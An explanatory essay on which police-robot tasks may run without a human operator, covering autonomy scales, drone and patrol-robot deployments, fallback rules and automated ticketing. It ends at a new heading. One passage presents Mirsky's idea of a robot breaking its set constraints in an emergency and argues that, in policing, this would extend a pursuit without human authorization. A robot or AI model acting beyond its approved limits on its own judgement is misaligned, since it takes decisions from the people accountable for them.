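# Which tasks may a police robot perform without a human operator?

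## What police robots are and what they now do on their own

A police robot is a machine used by police that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts physically on the world. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari use this definition in *Regulating Police Robots* because it covers both ground robots and aerial drones. It includes a self-driving patrol car but excludes a fixed camera with face-recognition software, which does not act physically on its surroundings. Isaacs and colleagues note that some legal scholars think no good legal definition of a robot exists, because people, algorithms, computers and ordinary machines overlap too much.

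Police in the United States got their first robots from the military. A federal programme in the early 1990s gave police forces wheeled and tracked machines, which they used mainly for bomb disposal and reconnaissance, according to CJTTEC's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a brief from a technology-testing centre linked to the US Justice Department. US forces have since added four-legged robots, drones, wheeled patrol robots and, in one Florida county, a self-driving car. Police abroad have put human-shaped robots (humanoids) on public duty.

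Many police robots move only when an operator controls them, but some now navigate and patrol without one. This difference matters more in policing than in warehouse work because police carry out coercive acts, which restrict or harm a person or compel obedience. Examples include stops, searches, arrests and the use of force.

### Teleoperation, autonomy and the loop

In teleoperation, a human remotely directs the robot's movements and actions. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) runs its four-legged "Digidog" this way. Under the department's policy for its tactical robots, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a trained operator stays at the scene, steers with a tablet and joystick, and keeps continuous control.

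Autonomy is the extent to which a robot carries out a given step of a task without human intervention. Isaacs and colleagues describe several degrees of it. In assisted teleoperation, the operator steers, but the robot avoids obstacles by itself. In supervisory control, the operator chooses a destination, watches the robot travel there and overrides it if necessary. In executive control, the operator sets only a high-level goal, such as patrolling a car park, and software determines how to achieve it. The same robot can operate at all these levels. An officer may drive it by hand in one operation and leave it to patrol unsupervised in another.

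A second vocabulary describes where the human stands in relation to an action:

- **Human in the loop:** the robot cannot take the action until a human approves it. Some four-legged robots with an arm can open a door with little input from the operator, but the operator has to give the command.
- **Human on the loop:** the robot acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. A deputy who sits at the wheel of a self-driving patrol car, ready to take over, holds this position.
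- **Human out of the loop:** the robot acts by itself and no human stands ready to stop it in time. The K5, a wheeled patrol robot made by the Californian company Knightscope, can patrol in this way if its user configures it to.

These labels describe individual actions better than whole machines. A K5 on an unsupervised patrol steers with no human in the loop, but if its camera picks up a burglary, an officer still has to make any arrest.

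### Robots that an operator steers

Bomb-disposal robots do the least without an operator. The NYPD's PackBot 525, a 58-pound tracked robot, can climb stairs and lift up to 44 pounds, but an operator watching live video directs each movement of its arm. Officers also stay in control when the robot carries a weapon. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman by remotely detonating explosives strapped to a bomb-disposal robot. Police also send small ground robots into buildings during hostage and barricade calls. WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds* reports that 300 to 400 US agencies use robots made by Transcend Robotics, but its only source for the figure is a sales director at the company.

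Four-legged robots do more by themselves, though nearly all of it is staying upright. Software uses sensor data to adjust each leg to the ground and to get the robot back up after a fall. When CJTTEC surveyed the field, it could identify only a handful of US agencies that had bought one. Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) reports that by November 2025 more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police tactical units) in the US and Canada were using Spot, the model the NYPD calls Digidog. That count came from Spot's manufacturer, Boston Dynamics.

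The NYPD's policy forbids using its robots for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control or immobilising a vehicle or suspect, and the department does not equip them with weapons or face recognition. Under the policy's heading on autonomous operation, the department states only that trained staff operate the robots manually. Police in Nottinghamshire, Britain, are testing a robot dog under similar limits. According to an April 2026 opinion essay in Observer, the robot goes first into armed sieges and hostage scenes, and officers make every decision about force.

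Drones sent to emergency calls have changed ordinary police work more than either. In 2018 the Californian city of Chula Vista began to launch drones from the roof of its police headquarters in answer to 911 calls, a scheme known as "drone as first responder". Operators in a control room fly the drone and pass its video to officers on the road. The figures that Isaacs and colleagues give, published by 2023, are these:

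| | Drones | Ground units |
|---|---|---|
| Average response, life-threatening calls | 3.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Average response, less urgent calls | 6.2 minutes | 10.5 minutes |

In nearly a quarter of cases, the operators cleared the call without sending a ground unit. In another case, a caller reported a man waving a gun, but the operator saw that he was holding a lighter and told the responding officers that he was unarmed.

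These numbers come from the police department's own records, as reported in a magazine article of November 2021, so they describe the programme's early years. The drones and the ground units may also have gone to different mixes of calls, which would make the two averages hard to compare. A drone that arrives in four minutes can observe the scene but cannot give first aid. Still, if that figure holds up, a quarter of calls needed no officer, which is a real reduction in police contact. A human operator made that judgement each time.

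Aviation law also limits how far a police drone can fly. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, known as Part 107, the pilot or an observer working with the pilot must keep the aircraft in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. A programme that answers calls across a whole city therefore needs a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, Part 108, to replace case-by-case waivers. These rules concern air safety and do not address what police may film when they arrive. The practice has spread well beyond Chula Vista. Police in St. Petersburg, Florida, for example, fly 14 drones alongside their Real-Time Intelligence Center, according to Police1's *You’re not going to outrun a drone* (2026).

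### Robots that patrol by themselves

Wheeled patrol robots are the police robots that most often work with nobody steering. They follow a route, film what they pass and read licence plates. Some models also flag events that the maker has defined in advance, such as a person in a closed area. Knightscope advertised "fully autonomous security robots that deter, detect and report" in the press release about its contract for a Manhattan subway station.

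Customers describe much more modest results than Knightscope does. The company credited its K5 in Huntington Park, California, with a 46% fall in crime reports and a 27% rise in arrests. The city's police chief admitted that he had few examples of arrests made because of the robot, though it had helped police investigate vandalism against itself. In Hayward, also in California, Knightscope publicised the damage that a teenager had allegedly done to one of its robots. MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* compared the company's account with the police report, which recorded that the K5 did not seem damaged and appeared to be working.

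In August 2026, the nonprofit newsroom Proof News reported in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* that it had found evidence of at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, and that at least 13 had ended. This is the closest thing to a national count, but it covers shopping centres and airports as well as police contracts, so it measures the patrol-robot industry more than police use. New York let its subway pilot lapse in 2024. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year pilot in a downtown park after less than ten months, during which the robot identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. San Antonio's airport tried a Knightscope robot for a month and found that it struggled to scan badges, navigate and respond efficiently to door alarms.

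A lack of arrests does not prove that a patrol robot is useless, because the robot may have deterred crime. But the cities seldom measured deterrence. In Salem, Oregon, complaints about a downtown car park fell sharply after a three-month trial of patrol robots, but the police sergeant in charge could not tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices had caused the drop.

The self-driving patrol car raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because most writing about it concerns the future. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida rolled out a converted Ford Explorer on 1 October 2025 under the name PUG, for "police unmanned ground" vehicle. It carries all-round cameras, licence-plate readers, a drone and a station for fingerprint and face scans. CBS News' launch report, *Miami-Dade authorities debut driverless police car to patrol neighborhoods*, said residents would get a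 cruiser with "no one behind the wheel". In *When the patrol car drives itself*, Cardona, a police captain, treated the car as already deployed and its potential as demonstrated.

The terms of the pilot are more modest. *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* (Cetoute, 2025) reported that a deputy would stay on board for at least the first year and that the car would keep out of high-speed pursuits. According to the launch announcement on Business Wire, the car was assigned to the Community Affairs Bureau for public events. In January 2026 a sheriff's spokesperson said the car was not yet active in the field, according to WLRN's *Nation's first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026). In the same article, an official of Policing Lab, the nonprofit that donated the car, said the car cannot pull over a vehicle or issue a ticket.

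Even how much the car drives itself is uncertain. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office's *Looking Back, Moving Forward Together* (2025) rates it at Level 3 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which means that the car drives itself under set conditions while a person stays ready to take over. The Policing Lab official, however, said that the car would fully control steering and braking only in a later phase, when it would keep to fixed routes inside a mapped boundary and a deputy could take over remotely. By his account, the pilot car is closer to an ordinary cruiser with many sensors.

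The benefits are also projections. In Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026), Policing Lab's managing partner spoke of about 8,000 patrol hours a year and a 20 to 30% reduction in crime where the car patrols. The first figure is 22 hours a day multiplied by 365. His timetable began with six months of community events, followed by six months to a year of tests in a closed area with a safety driver.

Even so, police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are considering autonomous cars that would follow preset downtown routes and stream live video to the department's crime centre, according to *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2 October 2026).

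Observer's essay describes two robots that police outside the US have put among crowds and traffic. Dubai Police introduced a patrol robot in October 2025 at Global Village, an entertainment complex, where it moves through the crowd by itself and sends video to a control centre. In January 2026 a traffic-directing robot started work at a busy junction in Wuhu, China. In *Humanoids in uniform*, Singh, a US police lieutenant, reports that Chinese police use humanoids to patrol public areas, help read licence plates and give people information, and that Dubai aims to make 25% of its security force robotic by 2030. His account is second-hand, and the 2030 target doesn't show what the robots can do now.

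### Do robots only observe?

The Observer essay generalizes from deployments like these that robots everywhere observe while humans decide. It explains that a camera image often doesn't show what the right response is. A person lying on the pavement at 3 a.m. may be drunk, ill or the victim of an assault, and each calls for a different response.

The rule describes the strictest forces well. The NYPD's policy amounts to a written version of it, and the Miami-Dade car's backers accept it for traffic stops and tickets. The rule is less accurate for the world as a whole, including some of the essay's own examples. A robot that directs traffic at a junction is doing more than observing, since drivers are supposed to obey it. The essay doesn't explain whether an officer or a program chooses the signals in Wuhu.

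Other robots may also be counterexamples to the essay's claim that humans decide everywhere. Isaacs and colleagues list robots that Tunisian police used to enforce a pandemic curfew, robots that Singapore police used against smoking in prohibited places, and a Chinese "road patrol robot" that picks out moving violations and identifies the drivers. In Tempe, Arizona, a man posted a video of a security robot on a private campus playing a demand that he "leave the premises". Each is a weak counterexample, because the published accounts do not establish whether a human approved the order or spoke it through the robot. If an officer spoke through the robot, the officer gave the order. But the same lack of evidence also undermines the essay's claim.

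A deeper problem with the word "observe" is that observing involves choices. The Miami-Dade car's software is supposed to adjust patrol routes in real time to crime trends, officers' input and data from the operations centre. If it works as the sheriff's office describes, the software helps choose which streets the car patrols, and therefore who comes within view of its cameras, before any deputy decides anything about a particular person. Software that flags a driver or pedestrian for attention also selects that person, even if an officer makes the stop.

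A robot can also injure someone just by moving around. In 2016 a Knightscope robot ran over a 16-month-old boy's foot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. Knightscope said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who then ran backwards into it. The robot was only patrolling, and nobody had authorised it to touch anyone, but the software that chose its path contributed to the injury.

A narrower version of the rule still holds, because there is no record in these deployments of a robot arresting, searching or deliberately using force on a person without a human decision. Much of this present practice depends on policies that a department can rewrite and on product plans that already include operation without a safety driver. The narrower rule also doesn't cover many acts that machines have begun to perform or soon could, such as choosing a route, following a person, reading a plate, flagging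 a suspect, telling someone to move along or issuing a fine. Possible criteria for deciding which of these need a human decision are the step of the task, the intrusion on the person, whether force is involved, the time available, the error rate and the chance that a supervising human would catch a mistake. Somebody also needs the authority to apply these criteria before the robot goes out.

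## Dividing a police task into steps

A police robot can be autonomous in one step of a task and teleoperated in the next, so asking whether the robot is autonomous rarely settles what police should let it do. For example, a drone can fly itself to an address and then hover while a pilot works the camera by hand. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* defines autonomy relative to a task. An agent that depends on another to complete a task lacks autonomy for that task, though it may have it for others. The paper also separates self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. A drone that lands itself when its battery runs low is self-sufficient but not self-directed.

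*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) similarly divides a weapon system into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate by themselves, but a person picks the target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun picks out targets with motion detectors, but its other functions are not autonomous. Calling both weapons "autonomous" would hide the most important difference between them, which is whether a person or the machine selects the target.

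*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Kim, Anthis and Sebo, reports that researchers usually treat a robot's autonomy as only a single measure of how far it works without human intervention. The practical alternative is to split a police task into steps and ask about the robot's autonomy in each one.

### Four stages of a task

The standard way to split a task comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

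1. **Gathering information:** the drone's camera films a street.
2. **Analysing it:** someone or something works out that the object in a man's hand is a gun.
3. **Choosing what to do:** someone or something decides to send four officers.
4. **Acting:** the order goes out and the officers set off.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A police drone might gather information with almost no help while a person makes every decision about how to respond.

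Parasuraman and colleagues measure the degree of automation on a ten-point scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives the human no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, which the human can reject. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and tells the human less at each level, until at level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

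This scale defines the loop terms more exactly. Up to level 5, a human is in the loop. At level 6, the human is on the loop if there is enough time to use the veto. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies the scale to both the choosing and the acting stages. A farm robot and a drone over an armed man would both count as level 6, but the farm robot may be able to wait ten minutes for a veto, while the drone usually cannot.

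Parasuraman and colleagues judge a proposed level of automation first by how it affects the human's performance, and second by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The second group of criteria deserves more weight in police work than they gave it, because the person harmed by a mistake is often the one being filmed, who had no say in the design.

Researchers in the model's own field have also criticized it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so predictions don't match real-life observations. This is a good reason not to use the model to forecast what a drone pilot will do at level 5. It still works as a checklist, because a police department using it has to state who performs the analysis as well as who gives the order.

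### Ten levels of robot autonomy

The Sheridan and Verplank scale describes computers that advise people. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, built a scale for robots, which also have to move around. They look at who senses the surroundings, who plans and who acts. The drone examples in this table do not come from their paper.

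| Level | Division of work | A drone looking for a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | The human does everything | An officer goes and looks |
| 2. Teleoperation | The human senses and plans; the robot helps to carry out the action | A pilot steers by joystick |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | The human steers; the robot intervenes when it senses trouble | The pilot steers, but the drone stops short of a wall |
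| 4. Batch processing | The human sets the goal and the plan; the robot carries them out | The pilot draws a search pattern and the drone flies it |
| 5. Decision support | Both produce plans; the human picks one | Software offers two search patterns and the pilot picks |
| 6. Shared control, human initiative | The robot senses, plans and acts; the human watches and may set new goals | The drone searches, and the pilot sends it to another street |
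| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | As above, but the robot asks for help when it has difficulty | The drone finds two men who fit and asks which to film |
| 8. Executive control | The human gives a general goal; the robot does the rest | The pilot types "find the man in the red jacket" |
| 9. Supervisory control | The robot does everything; the human monitors continuously and can override | The drone launches and searches by itself while a pilot watches |
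| 10. Full autonomy | The robot does everything without human intervention | The same flight with nobody watching |

Isaacs and colleagues use "supervisory control" more loosely, for a robot whose operator chooses the destination and then watches, which is nearer to level 6 here. Another ten-level scale, which includes "blended decision making" and "rigid system", is by Endsley and Kaber, but *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) credits it to later work by Beer and colleagues.

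To assign a level, Beer and colleagues have a designer first answer three questions: what task the robot is to perform, which aspects of it the robot should perform, and to what extent the robot can perform them. The designer then chooses a level and considers how it will affect the people who work with the robot. The second question is about what is desirable and the third about what is technically possible. Vendors' brochures tend to cover only the third. For the second, Beer and colleagues consider how critical the task is, who would be accountable for an error, and how complex the surroundings are.

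An autonomy level still combines sensing, planning and acting into one number. If a department gave a whole emergency call a single level, it would repeat the mistake of classifying the drone as simply autonomous or not. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* makes this argument about hospital robots. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what its software recommends, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions and remains accountable. The last item concerns authority, which a description of the robot's abilities cannot establish.

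### A drone answers a report of a man with a gun

A call like the one in Chula Vista, where the reported gun was a lighter, contains at least eight steps.

| Step | Who could do it | What a mistake costs | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | A dispatcher or pilot; software that reacts to the type of call | A wasted flight, or lost minutes if the drone stays on its roof | A pilot can recall the drone; nobody can recover the minutes |
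| Route | A pilot; an autopilot heading for a point that the pilot set | A late arrival; film of homes along the way | The pilot can change course; the film lasts until somebody deletes it |
| Obstacle avoidance | A pilot with a clear view; software | A collision, or a fall onto someone | Not if it causes a lasting injury |
| Finding the man | A pilot working from the caller's description; software that matches clothing | Police suspect the wrong man | Yes, until officers approach him |
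| Classifying the object | A pilot who zooms in; image-recognition software | A lighter passes for a gun, or a gun for a lighter | Only before officers act on it |
| Informing officers | A pilot by radio; an automatic alert; live video on officers' phones | Officers arrive expecting the wrong thing | Yes, if the correction reaches them in time |
| Speaking to him | A pilot through a loudspeaker; a recorded or synthetic voice | He misunderstands, panics or runs | The pilot can withdraw an order, but may be too late to stop his reaction |
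| Following him | A pilot; tracking software | Police follow an innocent man home, or the camera switches to a passer-by | The pilot can end the flight; police still know where he went |

Much of this automation is ordinary. In *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, Schneider and Wildermuth (2016) say drone pilots commonly set a destination and leave the flying to the autopilot. They also describe a more advanced mode, found only in experimental systems in 2016, in which a robot searches a bounded area, stops when it finds something and alerts its operator. Isaacs and colleagues mention commercial software that lets police drones patrol preset routes, so automating the flight path is no longer the main difficulty.

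The table's last column suggests that a human on the loop may be enough when someone can undo a mistake, because that person can watch the step and correct it. Otherwise, a human has to approve the step beforehand. But a mistake counts as reversible only if somebody notices it in time. If the software wrongly classifies a man as having no gun and the police close the call, the error is easy to reverse in principle, but nobody is still looking for it.

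Obstacle avoidance is an exception to this pattern. A falling drone can do permanent harm, and Isaacs and colleagues cite accidents outside policing in which drones struck people on the head, hit cyclists and cut off the tips of noses. Yet a pilot can't sensibly approve every swerve, because the drone would hit the obstacle before the pilot had read the request. Swerving also requires no judgement about whether a person is dangerous or has done anything wrong. A department can therefore use reversibility to identify the steps that need the most care, but it then has to ask whether a human would perform them better.

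### The Policing Project's line

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has published a framework for regulating police robots that divides the same call between operator and robot. Under this framework, human operators should decide where the robot navigates or patrols and how it interacts with its environment and with people. The robot may make some navigation decisions alone, such as those needed to avoid obstacles or hazards. Barry Friedman founded the centre and wrote *Regulating Police Robots* with Isaacs and Heydari, so agreement between the two documents is not independent support for either.

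Under the rule, software may recommend launching the drone, but a human must launch it. A launch at level 5 on Beer and colleagues' scale would comply, but one at level 9 would not, because at that level the pilot only watches what the drone has already begun. By the same reasoning, the Miami-Dade car's route software may propose streets for an officer to choose from, but if it redirects the car by itself, the department has given it a decision that the rule reserves for people.

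The Policing Project addresses speaking to the man in a separate provision. Only human operators should hold two-way conversations through a robot, and they should begin by identifying themselves and their agency. General announcements in an emergency are exempt. "Everyone stay indoors" clearly fits this exemption. "Put the gun down" is harder to classify because it may not call for a reply, but it orders one person to do something. The better reading is that a human must give this order, since it is clearly a way of interacting with a person.

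A human must also decide whether the drone follows the man, because that determines where the drone goes and how it treats him. The drone may still steer around a lamp post on its own.

The human-control rule has a gap in the middle of the call. Finding the man and classifying the object are neither navigation nor, in any obvious sense, interaction. They belong to the analysis stage of Parasuraman and colleagues, while the rule mostly covers choosing and acting. The framework covers analysis elsewhere, with a recommendation that regulation specify which kinds of analytics a robot may use. Such regulation could ban or permit weapon recognition, but it doesn't determine whether a person must check the result on a given call. In the Chula Vista case, the officers learned from that check that the man was unarmed.

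The rule also leaves open how much control is enough. The framework's standard is "a reasonable degree of control". It says courts have probably not had a chance to define this, and refers them to research on human-robot interaction. It does require automatic logs of operators' commands, so an investigator could find out whether a pilot or the software sent the drone after the wrong man.

### When a step decides more than it seems to

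Suppose the drone's software draws a box around the man's hand, labels it "handgun" and sends the picture to the approaching officers. Formally, the software has only analysed an image and the officers still choose what to do, but they have a few seconds, they can't see his hand themselves, and the label matches what the caller said. Unless something else could still change their minds, the label determines their decision.

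A useful test for any analysis step is to ask what would have to happen afterwards to change the outcome. If an officer would have to distrust the software without any new information, a human needs to decide earlier, at the classification step. In this call, the pilot could look at the image before the label goes out, or the system could send the picture without a label. Both options would slow the response if the gun is real. The software's accuracy also matters, as does the risk that pilots approve labels by habit, but even if the software were accurate, its label would in effect be the decision.

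The same test applies to a finding that there is no threat. In Chula Vista, a human operator decides whether to clear a call without sending officers. If software made that judgement, a finding of "no threat" would determine whether anyone came to help, even though it would sound like a harmless description.

Other steps look harmless when each flight is assessed on its own. A drone that films some back gardens on its way to a call intrudes very little on anyone. But by 2023, Chula Vista's drones had responded to more than 16,000 calls, according to Isaacs and colleagues. If each drone records from take-off to landing and the police keep all the footage, the route step produces a large archive of daily life in the city, even though no pilot decided to create one.

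The limit has to apply to the total, because a human asked to approve each flight separately would approve every one. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, argues that drones should not record on the way to an emergency. Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for recording, partly because it deters misuse and would help explain a crash. They suggest deleting the video after a fixed period unless it relates directly to an investigation. This would keep evidence that matters if a drone hits someone, but it depends on the police deleting the rest.

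The chance of at least one accident also grows with the number of flights. If a drone fell on somebody in one flight out of 10,000 (an invented rate), a pilot might never see it happen, but 16,000 flights would produce an average of 1.6 such accidents. A department should therefore assess each step both for a single call and for the number of calls it expects to answer.

### Operating conditions and safe fallback

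Every entry in the table for the gun call assumes that the equipment works where the police are using it. A robot's operating conditions are the places, weather, light, crowds and tasks for which somebody has tested and approved it. They differ between steps of the same flight. Schneider and Wildermuth note that detecting objects with cameras becomes problematic when the surroundings are cluttered, unfamiliar or badly lit. A drone with laser sensors might therefore avoid a wall at midnight but fail to tell a lighter from a gun. Approval for "night flights" would have to state which steps it covers.

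Firlej and Taeihagh would call such limits indirect control. Direct control is about how much the machine depends on a human, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control is about how much people can trust the machine's performance, which testing can help establish. In the gun call, it is hard to substitute one for the other. Testing can justify letting software steer the drone around trees, but it cannot show that following this particular man is right.

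A robot that reaches the limits of its operating conditions needs a safe fallback, a default action that puts people at little risk. On Mirsky's scale from 0 to 5, a level 3 machine works alone in some conditions and can prompt a human to take over. A level 4 machine works alone continuously within set constraints, and a human can override it. The handover at level 3 takes time, so a drone that can no longer identify the man should signal this while the pilot still has a usable picture.

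Mirsky also argues that machines should sometimes disobey, as guide dogs do when they refuse an order to walk into traffic. A drone that won't fly into a power line, whatever the pilot does with the joystick, applies the same principle and fits the Policing Project's exception for obstacles. Mirsky goes further and imagines a level 4 robot that breaks its constraints in an emergency, such as a warehouse robot that leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. This is much harder to accept in policing. A drone that crossed its approved boundary because the man was getting away would be extending a pursuit without human authorization. If the software can only refuse an order or stop, people still decide whether to exceed the drone's limits. But stopping can also cause harm if someone is bleeding on the pavement and the drone will not descend to look.

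A lost radio link is the hardest test of a fallback, because the robot can't receive instructions. Schneider and Wildermuth say that a rescue robot needs a continuous two-way link with little delay, secure against interference and normally fast enough for live video. They add that wireless links can become very unreliable in buildings and metal structures, where police also send robots. Suppose the man walks into a multi-storey car park, the drone follows him and the picture freezes. The pilot had been steering by hand, but the drone is now operating without human intervention, without anyone having decided that it should.

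One sensible rule is that a robot that loses its link may continue only the steps it was already allowed to perform alone. The drone can keep avoiding pillars and fly to a landing point that a human chose before take-off. It should stop following the man and must not speak to him. If part of the link returns before the pilot has a picture, the drone's software should not send officers any new classification. Firlej and Taeihagh report a similar rule in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, under which a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should end it or seek further human input. Without a link, the weapon can only end the engagement.

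A drone needs a more specific instruction than "stop" for when its link fails. Hovering drains the battery and leaves a camera over people with nobody in charge of it, landing at once could put the drone down on someone, and flying home may mean crossing a crowd. A human has to choose among these options for the specific site before the flight. When the link fails, the control room also has to tell the officers outside, or they may keep trusting a picture that is thirty seconds old.

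A ground robot that loses its radio signal can usually stop where it is, but in a narrow corridor it may then block the way out for a hostage. A cable avoids this loss of signal but can snag on furniture or on the robot itself. Schneider and Wildermuth also describe placing other robots along the way to relay the signal. This extends the operator's reach, but each relay can also fail, so the last robot in the chain still needs its own fallback.

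## Watching, stopping, searching and fining people

A police robot can intrude on people without touching them, by filming them, reading their number plates, questioning them or telling them to wait. US law requires officers to have more justification for greater intrusions. An officer needs no particular reason to walk down a public street, but needs specific grounds to stop a pedestrian and usually a judge's warrant to search a house. Meeting the higher thresholds requires somebody to make a judgement about a particular person. A robot can most easily take over tasks for which the law requires no such judgement, or only one that is close to a measurement.

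### Patrol, identification and questioning

Patrol requires the least justification. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that the power to patrol comes with the general job of enforcing the law. An officer doesn't have to explain why he walked past a particular house, so a robot patrolling a fixed route doesn't replace any legal judgement about the people it passes.

The comparison with an officer no longer holds when records accumulate, as they do with drone footage. A fleet of robots with plate readers can reveal where someone worships or receives medical treatment. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the US Supreme Court let police follow a car with a radio beeper without a warrant, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it generally required one for a person's phone-location history. *Search*, part of the Policing Project's framework, cites both cases and treats the law on robots as unsettled.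 It proposes that a state's attorney general, or a similar official, write rules on tracking and update them regularly.

Isaacs and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would require police to get a warrant before using robot-collected data to track a person over time. The rule suits patrol robots well because a judge can ask why the police want one driver's movements for the past month.

To identify a car or a person, an officer judges whether a plate or a face matches a record. Software can do this for a plate, and an officer can check the result by looking at the plate. A face is harder to check because two people can resemble each other. Isaacs and colleagues found police drone laws in 20 states, but only two of those states addressed face recognition. Either match shows at most who somebody is or who owns a car. It doesn't show that the person has done anything, unless the record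 contains a reason to act, such as an arrest warrant.

Police may also walk up to someone and ask questions without any suspicion, as long as a reasonable person would feel free to leave. The officer has to notice how the encounter looks to the other person. A robot could read out a question and record the answer, but its software would have trouble telling whether someone is staying to help or because a large machine is standing in front of them. *Rethinking the Fourth Amendment in the Age of Supercomputers* (Reid, 2017) lists weaker people skills and less common sense among eight problems with a future robot officer.

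A conversation can also become a detention without anyone intending it, for instance if the robot's navigation software parks it across the only exit. This supports the Policing Project's requirement that a human conduct any two-way conversation. The risk is greater after an arrest, when police must warn suspects of their rights before questioning them. Isaacs and colleagues would keep that rule for robots because the danger of coercion is at least as great with a robot.

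### Fines without an officer

Enforcing parking and speeding rules takes simpler judgement than most police work. It requires establishing that a car stood in a closed bay or exceeded a limit, which a sensor can often measure better than a person. Shay and colleagues (2015) point out that machines can now detect some offences, identify the offender and impose the penalty with no human involved. Police robots have mostly done less than this. Reid describes the Telebot, which researchers at Florida International University designed to patrol streets and hand out parking tickets, but an officer in a vest, arm bands and gloves controls its movements and speaks for it.

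An officer who sees an offence also decides whether to act on it. Supporters of automatic enforcement say this discretion leads to unfairness. Isaacs and colleagues cite research that police stop, search and arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans, and arrest them more often even for the same drug behaviour. A robot could in theory act against every driver who commits a violation, or against none. Capers (2018) argues more broadly in *Policing, Technology, and Doctrinal Assists* that technology can make policing fairer and more accurate.

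Automatic fines might also reduce roadside encounters. In the R Street Institute's *Will Ford’s driverless ‘Robocops’ lead to bias-free policing?*, Ian Adams of the libertarian think tank predicts fewer pretextual stops, in which police use a minor violation as an excuse to investigate something else. His prediction was about Ford's idea for a driverless patrol car, so it wasn't based on results. The number of encounters also won't fall if officers keep making the stops they now make while a robot mails tickets to everyone else.

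The main objection to full enforcement is that legislators never expected it. Shay and colleagues argue that many laws implicitly rely on leniency, and that inefficient human enforcement protects people from the literal text. Isaacs and colleagues add that people can lose their driving licences because of fines, and then have no way to get to work, and that heavy enforcement of minor offences can damage trust in the police. They suggest that a city might want perfect enforcement against lorries that block bus lanes but not against pedestrians who cross in the wrong place.

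One reply is that legislators should repeal or soften any law that they don't want the police to enforce fully, because unwritten leniency depends on which officer a driver meets and whether that officer likes the look of him. This is a good argument against relying on officers' moods, but legislators would find it hard to revise old laws before the robots arrive. They also can't list every good excuse in advance. For example, a driver who crosses a stop line to let an ambulance through has broken the rule as a sensor measures it, but most officers would ignore the violation.

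Built-in tolerances deal with part of this problem. Isaacs and colleagues give these examples:

- A speed camera issues a ticket only when a car exceeds the limit by ten miles per hour.
- A robot tickets a car in a no-standing zone only after 15 minutes, or only if the owner has done it before.
- A threshold separates petty littering from serious illegal dumping.

A tolerance gives every driver the same leniency, and a city can publish and debate it. But it still leaves choices to whoever writes the software. In one experiment, programmers who coded the same speed limit produced very different numbers of tickets. A tolerance also can't account for the driver who moved for the ambulance, because a person has to look at the video to see why he moved. An appeal would provide that review, and a city can refund a fine, so review afterwards is more acceptable here than for an arrest. But drivers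 with good excuses don't always have time to appeal. It would be better for an officer to look at the recording before the ticket goes out, at least for offences where good excuses are common. This fits Shay and colleagues' view that a city should deliberately preserve some human inefficiency when it automates enforcement.

Legislators might also need to change the size of the fine. A rough measure of deterrence is the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it. In an invented example, police catch one violation in 50 and fine the driver $200, so the expected cost of a violation is $4. If a robot catches every violation and the fine stays the same, the expected cost rises to $200. A city could therefore make the expected penalty 50 times as severe without voting on it, although drivers may not respond to risk so neatly. Isaacs and colleagues leave open whether legislators should lower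 fines in response, since some conduct may deserve a strong sanction however often police catch it.

### Where police send the robots

Robots can treat every driver they encounter identically and still produce unequal treatment across a city if police send most of them to a few districts. Suppose drivers in two districts speed equally often, but police have patrolled the northern one three times as heavily and written 300 tickets there and 100 in the south. Software that assigns robots in proportion to past tickets would send three-quarters of them north. The robots would again record and fine about three times as many violations there, and the new data would seem to confirm the old.

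Isaacs and colleagues warn of this effect in robots that predict where violations will occur. They also note that the NYPD sent its robot dog early on to a Bronx neighbourhood and a Manhattan housing project. Two deployments are too few to establish a pattern, and the department could reply that it sends equipment where it expects serious crime. But Joh, in *Automated Policing* (2018), expects automated decisions to come first to the neighbourhoods that already get the most police attention. If she is right, the early mistakes would fall on the people whom equal treatment should help most.

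Isaacs and colleagues describe the choice of location as a trade-off between efficiency and equity, and want elected lawmakers to make it. A city needs the right data to weigh the two. The Policing Project wants police to disclose the purpose of each deployment and whether it led to enforcement action. For traffic robots, a city should also publish violations per thousand passing cars. In the example above, the northern district looks three times as lawless when judged by total tickets, even though the two districts have the same violation rate.

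### What a stop requires

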